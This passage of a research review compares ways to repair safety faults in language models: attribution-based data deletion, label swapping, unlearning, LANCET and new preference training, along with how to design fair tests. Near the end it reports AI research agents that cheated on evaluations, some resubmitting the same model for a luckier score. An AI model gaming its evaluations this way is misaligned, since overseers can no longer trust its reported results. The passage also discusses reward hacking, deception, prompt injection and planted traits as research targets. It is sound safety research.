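| None (SFT checkpoint) | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
| Unchanged pairs | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
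| 30,000 deleted at random | 72.0 | 70.6 | 8.8 |
| 30,000 deleted by probing vector | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| 30,000 swapped at random | 68.5 | 73.5 | 10.8 |
| 30,000 swapped by probing vector | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |

Deleting pairs did not visibly reduce mathematics performance. Swapping labels lowered GSM8K scores by about four points whether the pairs were targeted or chosen at random, which supports the idea that reversed labels weaken DPO as a whole. IFEval scores remained steady in both cases. This is reassuring because IFEval contains harmless requests with formatting rules, and a careless repair might have taught the model to refuse them.

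Over-refusal is harder to judge. All 24 models trained on altered data, including the six with random alterations, refused more XSTest requests than the model trained on unchanged data, which refused 6.8%. Part of the apparent increase may therefore come from a lucky baseline run. For both deletion and swapping, the targeted and random models were within half a point of each other, and the standard errors are about two points.

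Ranking the whole dataset with the probing vector took 12 hours on an H100 processor and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the LLM judge cost about $500. Xiao and Aranguri describe their method as more than ten times cheaper than the others "once trained", which excludes the cost of finding 150 suitable prompts. That search involved grading 3.2 million responses, while the LLM judge needed to grade only about 757,000 to rank every pair. At the same price per response, the search would have cost about $2,100. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the LLM judge didn't need them. A less exhaustive search would probably have been enough, and a team that already has a query set would avoid most of this cost. The figures also leave out retraining, which every method requires.

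### Removing whole source models

Twenty language models had supplied the responses in OLMo 2's preference data. For each model, Xiao and Aranguri calculated the share of its preferred responses that ranked in the top 3,000. They then deleted every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares, and retrained.

For this test, they added a variant of the probing vector that compares each pair with all 150 prompt vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. It produced the best result in the study:

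| Ranking | Harmful responses | GSM8K | Pairs whose preferred response came from the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 1.17% | 74.2 | 92,622 |
| Probing vector | 2.33% | 72.1 | 99,004 |
| LLM judge | 3.03% | 72.9 | 32,099 |
| LESS | 3.28% | 70.3 | 49,159 |

The last column understates how much data each deletion removed, because it leaves out pairs where one of the four models supplied only the rejected response. By this count, the two best results came from removing about a quarter of the dataset, and the other two from removing much less. Xiao and Aranguri do not report a test that removed four models at random, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right models.

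The four models behind the best result were two versions of InternLM, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o, which had also graded the data. None of them was clearly the source of the fault. The most over-represented, InternLM-2.5-20B, had 1.44% of its preferred responses in the top 3,000, compared with 0.79% for the dataset as a whole. Most of the deleted pairs may have been unrelated to the fault, yet mathematics performance did not fall. A developer with plenty of preference data could therefore use this crude repair, provided the dataset records which model wrote each response.

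All of these results come from one fault in one model family. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 shows the same fault more strongly, complying about 25% of the time, but Xiao and Aranguri ran their repairs only on the seven-billion-parameter version. They also did not collect new preferences for this fault, so the study does not show whether a few thousand new pairs would have repaired it better than changing the old ones.

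### Pruning a reward model's data

Preference data may also contain ordinary labelling errors that make a reward model less accurate without causing any particular fault. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested whether influence scores could find such errors. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama reward model on about 8,500 human comparisons of short summaries. To reduce computation, they left out the original posts, so the model could learn what a good summary looks like but not whether it was accurate.

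They calculated each training pair's average influence on the loss for 100 validation pairs, deleted the pairs that seemed most harmful and retrained. Removing 10% of the data raised accuracy by 1.5%, but this difference was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as the full dataset.

Comparing gradients directly, without the Hessian, was no better than random choice at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked most helpful left it at about 56%. A test that removes helpful data is therefore weak evidence of how well a method finds harmful data. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias did not train a language model with the pruned reward model, so any effect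 on responses is unknown.

### Unlearning pairs instead of retraining

Deleting pairs normally requires retraining. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to avoid this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*. They collect an RLHF-trained model's responses to 500 prompts and mark about the worst quarter as unsatisfactory. For each bad response, they search the reward model's training data for pairs whose differences between preferred and rejected responses can be averaged to reproduce it, choosing those nearest to it by internal representation. In the cases they list, the search identified 2.2–2.4% of the pairs.

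They don't treat these pairs as mislabelled. In one example, the model recommends leggings and a loose T-shirt for a job interview. The search traces this partly to a pair about comfortable trousers, where the preferred response is good advice for casual wear. Deleting the pair might make the model worse at answering questions about casual clothes.

Liu and colleagues train the reward model to assign a lower probability to the pairs' labels, rather than deleting the pairs. They then use the altered rewards to train the language model on the prompts it had answered badly. On the other prompts, a KL penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour.

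This kind of unlearning resembles label swapping, except that it has no natural stopping point, so the developer has to choose one. Let m be the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. Both methods push m down, but the push from a swapped label is proportional to σ(m) and fades once the order has reversed, while the push from unlearning is proportional to 1 − σ(m) and keeps growing as m falls. At m = −2, these factors are 0.12 and 0.88.

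Liu and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and summarisation, with models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and two reinforcement-learning algorithms. They had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with those of its SFT version. The RLHF models won 67–71% of these comparisons before the repair and 73–80% after it. The KL penalty was essential, because without it the repaired models beat their earlier versions on 84–92% of the prompts they had previously answered badly, but on only 32–46% of all 500 prompts.

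These gains are substantial, but their cause is uncertain because the repaired models also received extra training on prompts they had answered badly. Liu and colleagues did not compare them with a model given the same extra training under the original reward model, or with one retrained after deleting the pairs. The outside reward model that flagged the bad responses, using a threshold based on human judgements, was also one of the two graders. The repair required new judgements of which responses were bad, though no new preference pairs.

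### Inspecting preference data before training

A developer could avoid some repairs by finding bad pairs before training on them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tried this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) with Dolci, the preference dataset used to train Olmo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of them matching recognisable concepts. They grouped related features, found which groups were more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and predicted that DPO would strengthen the concepts those groups represented.

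They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and compared its responses before and after DPO. Across the whole dataset, the predictions matched the changes closely, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. These tests used prompts from Dolci, so they don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

The inspection found pairs whose preferred responses complied with harmful requests, often because the request was framed as fiction. After DPO, the model did worse on standard tests of resistance to such requests. The method also found much narrower problems, such as pairs that taught the model to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, or to add links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive subjects.

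Bhalla and colleagues work at Goodfire, which is building the method into a commercial product called Silico. One of them, Aranguri, also co-wrote the OLMo 2 study, so the two are not independent. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the work, says that training on the "debugged" dataset improves both safety and performance. The paper gives a more qualified picture. It compares several interventions on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Reward shaping leaves the dataset alone and changes the reward:

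r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

Here s measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the data give a harmful answer 1 point more than a refusal, and the harmful answer's s is 2 higher. Setting λ to 0.5 cancels the harmful answer's advantage, and setting it to 1 puts the refusal ahead by 1 point. Deleting the bad pairs can remove the incentive to comply but doesn't penalize complying, which may be why it worked less well. Swapping their labels would add a penalty, but Bhalla and colleagues did not test that.

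As a check, the researchers also planted traits in 5% of the data, including a habit of mentioning goblins, which then appeared in about half of the model's responses. The interventions greatly reduced most of these traits. The experiment is better evidence that the method can remove a fault than that it can find one, because the researchers built their detectors from separate examples of traits they already knew about. Goodfire nevertheless presents the goblin test as proof of both.

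The method was much less successful with the narrow problems it found in Dolci. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of them, but only invented links showed a statistically significant drop, and they remained more common than before DPO. Another problem was a tendency to write a peculiar kind of fan fiction, which was weaker in the SFT model. DPO still strengthened this tendency after the researchers deleted the matching preference pairs. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, and they think DPO was amplifying something the model had already learned there. If so, cleaning the preference data alone would not be enough.

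## Designing a fair comparison

Most of the studies described so far test only one kind of repair. Comparing the results of an attribution study with those of a preference-training study would be misleading, because the faults, models and tests all differ. A fair comparison applies each repair separately to the same faulty model and grades the results in the same way.

Before training anything, the researchers should write down the fault, the training stage they will repeat, the test prompts, and how large a difference would matter. If they choose any of these after seeing results, they can easily favour one method without meaning to.

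### Arms and baselines

An arm is one version of the training in an experiment. If the fault shrinks in the attribution arm, the ranking may have had little to do with it. The other arms test rival explanations:

| Arm | Rival explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Unrepaired model, retrained on unchanged data | The fault varies between runs, and this run happened to show less of it |
| Checkpoint from before the faulty stage | The repair simply undid the whole stage |
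| Random deletion of the same size | Removing any data would have helped as much |
| Deletion by a classifier or LLM judge | Reading the examples would have worked as well as attribution |
| All known bad examples removed | Deletion failed because no deletion could have worked |
| Targeted human preferences | New judgements would have worked better |
| The same pairs labelled by AI | The new prompts and responses helped, whoever labelled them |

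The unrepaired model should come from a new training run, because a comparison with the released weights would mix the effect of the repair with the effects of chance and of different software and hardware.

A repair has to preserve the gains made since the earlier checkpoint. OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint scored about 19 points lower in mathematics than the model after DPO, so a repair that ended up near that checkpoint would have lost most of what the model learned from DPO.

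Random deletion needs several draws. In one test from *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, models fine-tuned on three random selections of data scored 59.4, 60.2 and 60.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model fine-tuned on the data LESS selected scored 60.0. A researcher who had drawn only the worst random selection would have concluded that LESS helped.

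Researchers can remove every bad example only if they know which examples are bad. For a natural fault, they can read a random sample of the data to estimate the number of bad examples, and check every example that any of the methods ranked highly. Removing the bad examples they find still only approximates clean data.

The two preference arms should use identical prompts and responses, so that only the labels differ. An experiment without the human arm can't show what human judgement adds. Zhang and colleagues' test of LANCET has this limit because GPT-4o supplied the corrections. New preferences also give the model extra training, which researchers can control for by training another copy of the faulty model on old preference pairs for the same number of steps.

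Deletion has the opposite effect, since a smaller dataset means fewer updates. Random deletion controls for that too. Paulo and colleagues also checked the effect of fewer updates directly by repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of training steps, which made almost no difference to their results.

### Testing whether the repairs add up

A developer doesn't have to choose between the repairs, so the experiment should include both together. This takes four models, which start from the same checkpoint. Two repeat the faulty stage on the original data and two on the cleaned data. One model in each pair then trains on the new preferences, and the other trains for the same number of steps on old pairs from its own dataset. With invented fault rates, the results might be:

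| | No new preferences | New preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 8% | 3% |
| Cleaned data | 4% | ? |

Cleaning saves 4 percentage points and new preferences save 5. Together they can't save 9, because the fault started at 8%, so it makes more sense to compare proportions. Cleaning leaves half of the fault and new preferences leave three-eighths. If the two work independently, they should leave three-sixteenths, or 1.5%. The researchers can measure the departure from this with

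I = log p(both) − log p(cleaned only) − log p(preferences only) + log p(neither)

where p is the fault rate. Independence gives zero. If the missing figure were 3%, I would be positive, and cleaning would have added nothing once the model had the new preferences. If it were 0.5%, I would be negative, and each repair would have made the other more effective. That could happen if the old bad pairs had been working against the new ones.

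The new pairs should be the same in both rows, or the data would differ in two ways. This puts the cleaned model at a slight disadvantage, because the responses come from the unrepaired model and may contain mistakes that the cleaned model no longer makes. A team doing a real repair would sample from the cleaned model instead, and the researchers could add that as a fifth condition.

### Counting the costs

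Each repair's budget should include everything a team would have to pay for. Attribution requires a query set (Q), scoring (S) and retraining (R). New preferences have a fixed cost (F) for writing prompts, sampling responses and training, plus a cost c for each of n labels. The two cost the same when

Q + S + R = F + cn

so the number of labels at equal cost is

n* = (Q + S + R − F) / c

Suppose the attribution arm costs $50 for queries, $30 for scoring and $1,000 for retraining, while the preference arm costs $150 plus $1 a label. These figures are assumptions, although $30 matches the cost of scoring OLMo 2's data with the probing vector, and $1 is Lambert's lower figure for a human label. The two arms then cost the same at (50 + 30 + 1,000 − 150) / 1 = 930 labels, and the preference arm is cheaper if it needs fewer.

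The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Labels at equal cost |
|---|---|
| None | 930 |
| Scoring costs $320, as LESS did for OLMo 2 | 1,220 |
| The team retrains five times to find the best deletion size | 4,930 |
| Each label costs $10 | 93 |
| AI labels at one cent each | 93,000 |

If the developer was going to repeat the stage anyway, retraining adds no cost. Attribution then costs $80, which is less than the preference arm costs before any labelling.

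Scoring training examples can take more computing than training on them. Jiao and colleagues needed about 4 hours on one GPU to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 examples. Scoring those examples took 2.5 hours with LESS and 12 hours with EK-FAC.

At the 13% rate estimated earlier for OLMo 2, 930 labels would yield only about 120 useful pairs, meaning pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. Researchers should report both the number of labels and the number of useful pairs.

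The comparison should measure the fault at several budgets, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 labels, because the same budget could test one repair at its best and the other well before or after its best. When Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on different amounts of preference data, performance peaked at different amounts for different tasks.

### Injected and natural faults

When researchers inject a fault by adding bad examples to the training data, they can count how many of those examples a method finds, and train a model without them. But injected examples may be unusually easy to find. A natural fault is a more realistic test, but researchers have no complete list of its causes, and only retraining can show whether a method's ranking of the training examples was useful. A good comparison uses both kinds of fault, because methods that removed an injected fault in Rosser and Lee's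 experiments mostly failed on behaviours that arose naturally.

DATE-LM shows how much results depend on test design. It covers three uses of attribution: choosing useful training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to their sources. To test how well methods find toxic or biased examples, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They scored each attribution method's ranking of the examples by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 for a random one in this test.

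They then added up to 121 examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. These look like the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. For Llama 3.1 8B, LESS's average score fell from 0.63 to 0.37, and that of a method that compares the model's internal representations fell from 0.99 to 0.59. WildGuard's score hardly changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. A developer who deleted those refusals by mistake could make the fault worse. Real safety training data contain many refusals, so a test that injects unsafe examples should include refusals too.

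The query set mattered even more. With a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, LESS scored 0.72 on one dataset when the queries were unsafe examples held out from that dataset, but only 0.006, no better than chance, when the queries were the model's own harmful responses. This supports the idea that the choice of queries explains much of the gap between Pan and colleagues' good results with attribution and Li and colleagues' poor ones.

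Test design also affected which method was better at tracing facts. On an older benchmark, keyword search ranked 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 26% for gradient similarity. Jiao and colleagues built a new test with altered facts, such as replacing Microsoft with Google, so that shared words were less helpful for finding the supporting examples. On this test, keyword search found 31% and gradient similarity found 63%.

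DATE-LM has less to offer on repair. Jiao and colleagues deleted each method's top 30 unsafe examples, retrained, and had GPT-4o rate the new model's responses to harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the percentages with the worst possible rating were:

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| With unsafe examples | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| No unsafe examples | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
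| 30 deleted by LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| 30 deleted by WildGuard | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| 30 deleted by representations | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

LESS did best of the three deletion methods on every dataset, but some of the results are hard to explain as effects of deletion. On ToxicChat, all three methods produced a safer model than training with no unsafe examples, even though at least 67 of the 97 unsafe examples were still in the data. On JailbreakBench, deletion based on representations made the model much worse. With the Pythia model, LESS ranked the JailbreakBench examples perfectly, so all 30 it deleted were unsafe, yet the rate of harmful responses rose from 38.7% to 42.0%.

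Differences between training runs are the most likely explanation. The figures are averaged over five rounds of sampling responses, but this doesn't reduce the randomness from training. The test also has no baseline that deletes random examples, which would show how large these differences are. It doesn't measure over-refusal or lost skills, or include preference training, so DATE-LM mainly tests how well methods find bad data. The bad-advice experiments showed that a method can be better at finding bad data and still produce a slightly worse repair.

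### Ten faults and 1,601 attempted repairs

Preference training does appear in a much larger study of repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to repair ten faults. The faulty models were open ones with about two to seven billion parameters. Each attempted repair could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and could not use answers written by a stronger model. The best repairs closed these shares of the gap between the faulty model's score and a perfect score:

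| Fault | Behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what the model knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% |
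| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps to gain advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each figure combines three to five benchmarks. For one benchmark, with scores from 0 to 1, the share of the gap closed is

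(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The researchers took the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven repairs. If a repair closed 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 42% and the geometric mean 26%. A repair that made no improvement on even one benchmark would score zero.

Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% mainly used SFT and 28% used preference optimisation such as DPO. Another 14% used self-distillation, in which a model learns to match its own outputs or those of a modified copy. The mix depended on the fault. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation. For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents began with SFT and switched to preference optimisation when it scored better.

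The agents built their data from templates, public datasets and the faulty model's own responses, without collecting new human preferences. They did not trace a fault to the data that caused it and repeat the original training, which the 30-minute limit would have ruled out. The study therefore compares ways of adding new training.

One further experiment did separate the data from the training method, for sycophancy only. In the paper's later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the researchers ran the search again with restrictions:

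| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| SFT on selected public examples | 6.0% |
| SFT on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| SFT on any data, plus a KL penalty towards a copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

Choosing or building better examples achieved little until the agents could also change how the model learned from those examples. The best unrestricted method used self-distillation from a copy of the model whose activations the agents had shifted away from sycophancy, so it isn't evidence for preference training either. Each row came from only one search, and nobody tested whether deleting the data behind the sycophancy would have worked.

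### What to measure

The main measure is how often the fault appears on prompts that nobody used to build the query set, collect preferences or choose between versions of a repair. Because this measure counts yes-or-no outcomes, it can miss a partial change. Sindlinger and colleagues note this problem in their grammar tests, where a model could lose much of its strong preference for the correct sentence after filtering and still count as having learned the rule. A comparison that also reports the probability of a typical harmful response would show such changes.

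Over-refusal needs its own test set of harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues show that a harm benchmark is misleading without one. When they ran their search for jailbreak repairs on a single benchmark, HarmBench, the methods they later rejected for over-refusal closed 80% of the gap, while those they accepted closed 29%. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

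When comparing capability, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then use enough prompts to detect it. Anthropic's summary of the automated-researchers study says that the repairs improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". But the paper's appendix reports that scores for following instructions fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and that one repair lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. These repairs passed because the check used only 200 to 300 questions per benchmark and could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. For a score near 60%, measuring a difference to within 3 points takes about 2,000 prompts per model, or fewer if researchers compare the two models' answers prompt by prompt.

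A repair can also change behaviour that nobody thought to test. Researchers can look for such changes by running tests for other faults and by having people compare answers to ordinary requests without knowing which model wrote them. When Chen and colleagues tried to repair ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, 135 of 340 attempts made the model more likely to help with harmful activities, though the increases were rarely large.

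If a language model grades the responses, people should grade a sample from every arm to check its grades. Agreement with another model isn't a substitute. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, found a correlation of about 0.9 between their judge's ratings and those of GPT-4.1-mini, but the two models could make the same mistakes.

A judge's overall agreement with people can also be misleadingly high. If 8% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with people 92% of the time. Reporting separately how many harmful responses the judge catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags is more informative. If a judge catches 90% of the harmful responses and flags 3% of the harmless ones, a repair that lowers the true rate from 8% to 2% would appear to lower it from 10% to 4.7%. The measured reduction would be about half, although the true reduction is three-quarters.

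### Separate judges for training and grading

Labellers should not also grade the repair, whether they are people or models. If researchers had graded OLMo 2 using GPT-4o with the same instructions as for its preference pairs, harmful answers might have scored highly, making the fault look like an improvement.

Choosing between versions of a repair causes a similar problem, even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose a team tries 150 equally good repairs and random error in the scores has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be about 8 points too high on average, and grading the winner with the same test will hide this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their headline figures are too high for this reason, since each is the best of roughly 150. Some of their agents exploited the bias deliberately. The researchers caught 39 attempts at cheating, and in 26 of them an agent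 resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

Their main experiment properly separated selection from testing. The agents optimised for one set of benchmarks, the researchers used a second set to choose among the leading methods, and they tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another. In a later experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Petri was used for both selection and testing. The agent tried more than 50 training datasets, and the model trained on the best one scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Since the agent had chosen that dataset by its audit score, a different test might show a wider gap.

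The same bias arises when one arm gets more attempts than another. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for repair ideas, and the agents' best methods beat the best human ideas for all seven faults the humans worked on. But only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a test of attribution against new preferences, each arm should get the same budget for tuning, including deletion sizes, label counts and training settings.

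### Repeating the training

Two models trained in the same way can differ in safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes training five models for each combination of starting model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training.

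Larger models also vary between training runs, and some measures vary much more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, with different seeds. The differences between those runs were larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method it tested. All three models always reasoned in Greek, but the share of answers missing the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Researchers therefore need to measure the variation for the specific fault they are studying.

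Sampling responses adds more randomness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a study by Larsen in which a model switched between refusing and answering about a quarter of prompts when only the sampling seed and temperature (which controls how random the responses are) changed. It also cites evidence that models can diverge even when researchers fix every seed, because some computations on graphics processors don't give exactly the same result each time.

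The uncertainty in an arm's average fault rate is roughly

variance ≈ σ²(runs) / R + σ²(prompts) / P + σ²(samples) / (R × P × K)

for R training runs, P prompts and K responses per prompt from each run. More prompts reduce the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged. Suppose the fault rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which is plausible for OLMo 2 given that its random deletions alone differed by up to 1.5 points. With one run per arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about 1.4 points, however many prompts the researchers use. With five runs per arm, it falls to about 0.6, and the 95% interval extends about 1.5 points either way. That would be enough to distinguish a fault rate of 2% from one of 5%, but not 2% from 3%.

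Repeated runs should vary more than the seed, because other parts of each repair also involve chance. Each run of random deletion should remove different examples. The attribution runs should use query sets built from different prompts, and the preference runs should use labels from different people. Otherwise the result may depend on one lucky query set or one careful group of labellers.

This retraining is expensive, which Xiao and Aranguri give as one reason for studying only one fault. Five of the arms (unchanged data, random deletion, a classifier or judge, attribution, and all known bad examples removed) require repeating the whole stage. At the assumed $1,000 a run, five runs of each would cost $25,000. A team that can't afford this would learn more from running three arms five times each than from running every arm once.

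## Experiments that compare the two directly

The LANCET study comes closest to a direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues repaired the same faulty models in several ways, some using influence scores and others using corrected responses. Two older studies compare training on feedback with methods that act on bad data, but neither traces a fault to the training examples that caused it.

In the abstract of their December 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues claim that LANCET "can outperform methods that rely on collecting human preferences". In the conference version, published in April 2025, they claim instead that LANCET generalises better to unfamiliar harmful prompts than every method they compared it with. The experiments support the second claim better than the first.

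### Injecting the fault and choosing queries

Zhang and colleagues could not find a dataset with a known fault and known causes, so they injected one. They mixed unsafe responses with safe ones and trained models on the mixture by SFT:

| Dataset | Safe examples | Unsafe examples | Queries | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 39,819 | 1,890 | 92 | 91 |
| BeaverTails | 11,604 | 1,350 | 135 | 1,000 |
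| Anthropic-HH | 43,724 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |

The unsafe share ranged from about 2% to 10%. To cover many kinds of harm, the researchers grouped similar unsafe examples and took some from each group. For Anthropic-HH, the unsafe examples were rejected responses from its harmlessness subset, and some of these may only have been worse than the preferred response. The researchers also trained a clean model on the safe examples alone.

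For the query set, the researchers used prompts they had not injected, from the same groups as the injected ones. The faulty model answered each prompt three times, and a cost model scored how harmful the answers were. The researchers kept the prompts where training on the unsafe data had raised harmfulness most. A developer whose model has a naturally occurring fault can't choose queries this way without already knowing which data to leave out.

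### Scoring examples with LinFAC

LinFAC is a cheaper relative of EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer separately. Part of every transformer block consists of two layers, one that expands a list of D numbers to kD numbers and one that shrinks it back to D. LinFAC treats the pair as a single layer with D inputs and D outputs. By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, the main matrix calculation then takes work proportional to

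- 2(k³ + k² + k + 1)D³ for EK-FAC
- 4D³ for LinFAC

With the usual k of 4, these come to 170D³ for EK-FAC and 4D³ for LinFAC, so LinFAC needs about 42 times less computation for this step. LinFAC also sums the gradients over a whole response before estimating curvature, while EK-FAC treats the tokens as independent.

Even with this saving, the researchers did not score the whole dataset. They first retrieved 100 examples by TF-IDF, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, and ranked only those by influence. An unsafe example that shared no distinctive words with a query was therefore unlikely to be ranked. Among the retrieved examples, LinFAC found the injected ones about as accurately as EK-FAC or better on all three datasets. This result is better than Li and colleagues' tests of other influence methods would suggest, but the keyword search had already reduced the number of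 examples to rank.

Scoring training examples against one query at a time can make harmful ones look beneficial. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so an example that makes a model more likely to suggest robbing a bank can make it less likely to suggest selling drugs. That example then looks beneficial if the query is about selling drugs. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped similar queries and averaged their gradients.

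### Training on the ranked examples

LANCET does not delete anything or repeat a training stage. It trains the faulty model further, using old examples from both ends of the ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, an example z⁺ with a positive score I⁺ makes the harmful query responses more likely, and an example z⁻ with a negative score I⁻ makes them less likely. Each training pair contains one of each:

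u = I⁺ log [π(y⁺ | x⁺) / π₀(y⁺ | x⁺)] + I⁻ log [π(y⁻ | x⁻) / π₀(y⁻ | x⁻)]

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the faulty model it started from. The researchers scale the influence scores so that the largest has magnitude 1. Because I⁻ is negative, lowering u makes the response in z⁺ less likely and the one in z⁻ more likely. The formula resembles the DPO loss, with influence scores in place of labels and the constant β.

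LANCET's resemblance to DPO is only loose. In DPO, both responses answer the same prompt, which is why the uncomputable term Z(x) cancels. LANCET's pairs usually have different prompts, so Z(x) takes different values and doesn't cancel, and the DPO derivation no longer applies. In one published case, the query asks for help getting away with a crime, and the examples at the two ends of the ranking are about getting away with a hate crime and framing someone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs differ from ordinary preference data, and they rely on experiments to show that training on them works.

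The loss they print for reducing a fault is

L = log σ(u)

Suppose the scores are 0.8 and −0.6, and training has halved the probability of the harmful response and doubled that of the good one. Then u is about −0.97, and the strength of the push on u, 1 − σ(u), has grown from 0.5 to 0.73. With a true DPO loss, −log σ(−u), the strength would be σ(u), which would have fallen to 0.27. Taken literally, LANCET's loss behaves more like the unlearning method of Liu and colleagues, whose push also grows as training succeeds. Zhang and colleagues say their method avoids gradient ascent (training a model to do worse on chosen examples), but the printed formula is gradient ascent on a pairwise loss. Their code may differ from the formula.

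Two other terms keep the model from changing too much. One applies to old examples that had little influence on the fault:

r − log r − 1, where r = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

This term is zero if the response is as likely as before, 0.19 if it is half as likely and 0.31 if it is twice as likely. The other term penalises any change to the parameters. Training ran for 4,000 steps, each with 8 examples for the correction and 24 for preserving other behaviour.

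LANCET needs no new responses because the old data already contained good ones. On Safe RLHF, it could use nearly 40,000 safe examples. It would have had much less to use in data such as Paulo and colleagues' career advice, where every example was bad.

### Results on Llama 3.1

For the comparison with preference training, the researchers obtained corrected versions of the faulty model's bad responses. They used SFT to train one copy of the model to imitate the corrections and DPO to train another to prefer them. They also trained both copies on some old data to preserve earlier skills.

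The results for Llama 3.1 8B on Safe RLHF were:

| Model | Harmfulness, query prompts | Harmfulness, new prompts | Helpfulness, new prompts | Quality, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 0.784 | 0.723 | 0.474 | 3.12 |
| Retrained without unsafe data | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.449 | 4.70 |
| SFT on corrections | 0.657 | 0.727 | 0.478 | 4.12 |
| DPO on corrections | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.481 | 4.64 |
| LANCET | 0.616 | 0.587 | 0.510 | 5.82 |

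Harmfulness and helpfulness are average scores from two grading models, so a harmfulness score of 0.587 doesn't mean that 58.7% of responses were harmful. The researchers graded quality themselves, and only on the query prompts.

On the prompts where the fault was already known, LANCET and DPO performed almost equally well. On the 91 new prompts, DPO training on corrections barely changed harmfulness, while LANCET lowered it by 0.136. Each figure is an average of three training runs. If the published margins are standard deviations between runs, the gap between LANCET and DPO is about three times its standard error, so chance differences in training are unlikely to explain it. That standard error doesn't include variation from the choice of prompts, which could matter with only 91 of them.

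Removing all the injected examples and retraining lowered harmfulness on new prompts only to 0.630. Most of the score therefore had other causes, and deleting injected data could not be expected to lower it much further. LANCET's lower score suggests that it also suppressed harmful answers that the injected data didn't cause, although the difference of 0.043 from the retrained model is only about as large as the published margins on the two figures (0.035 and 0.042). Suppressing those answers is useful to a developer, but it isn't evidence that LANCET traced them to their source.

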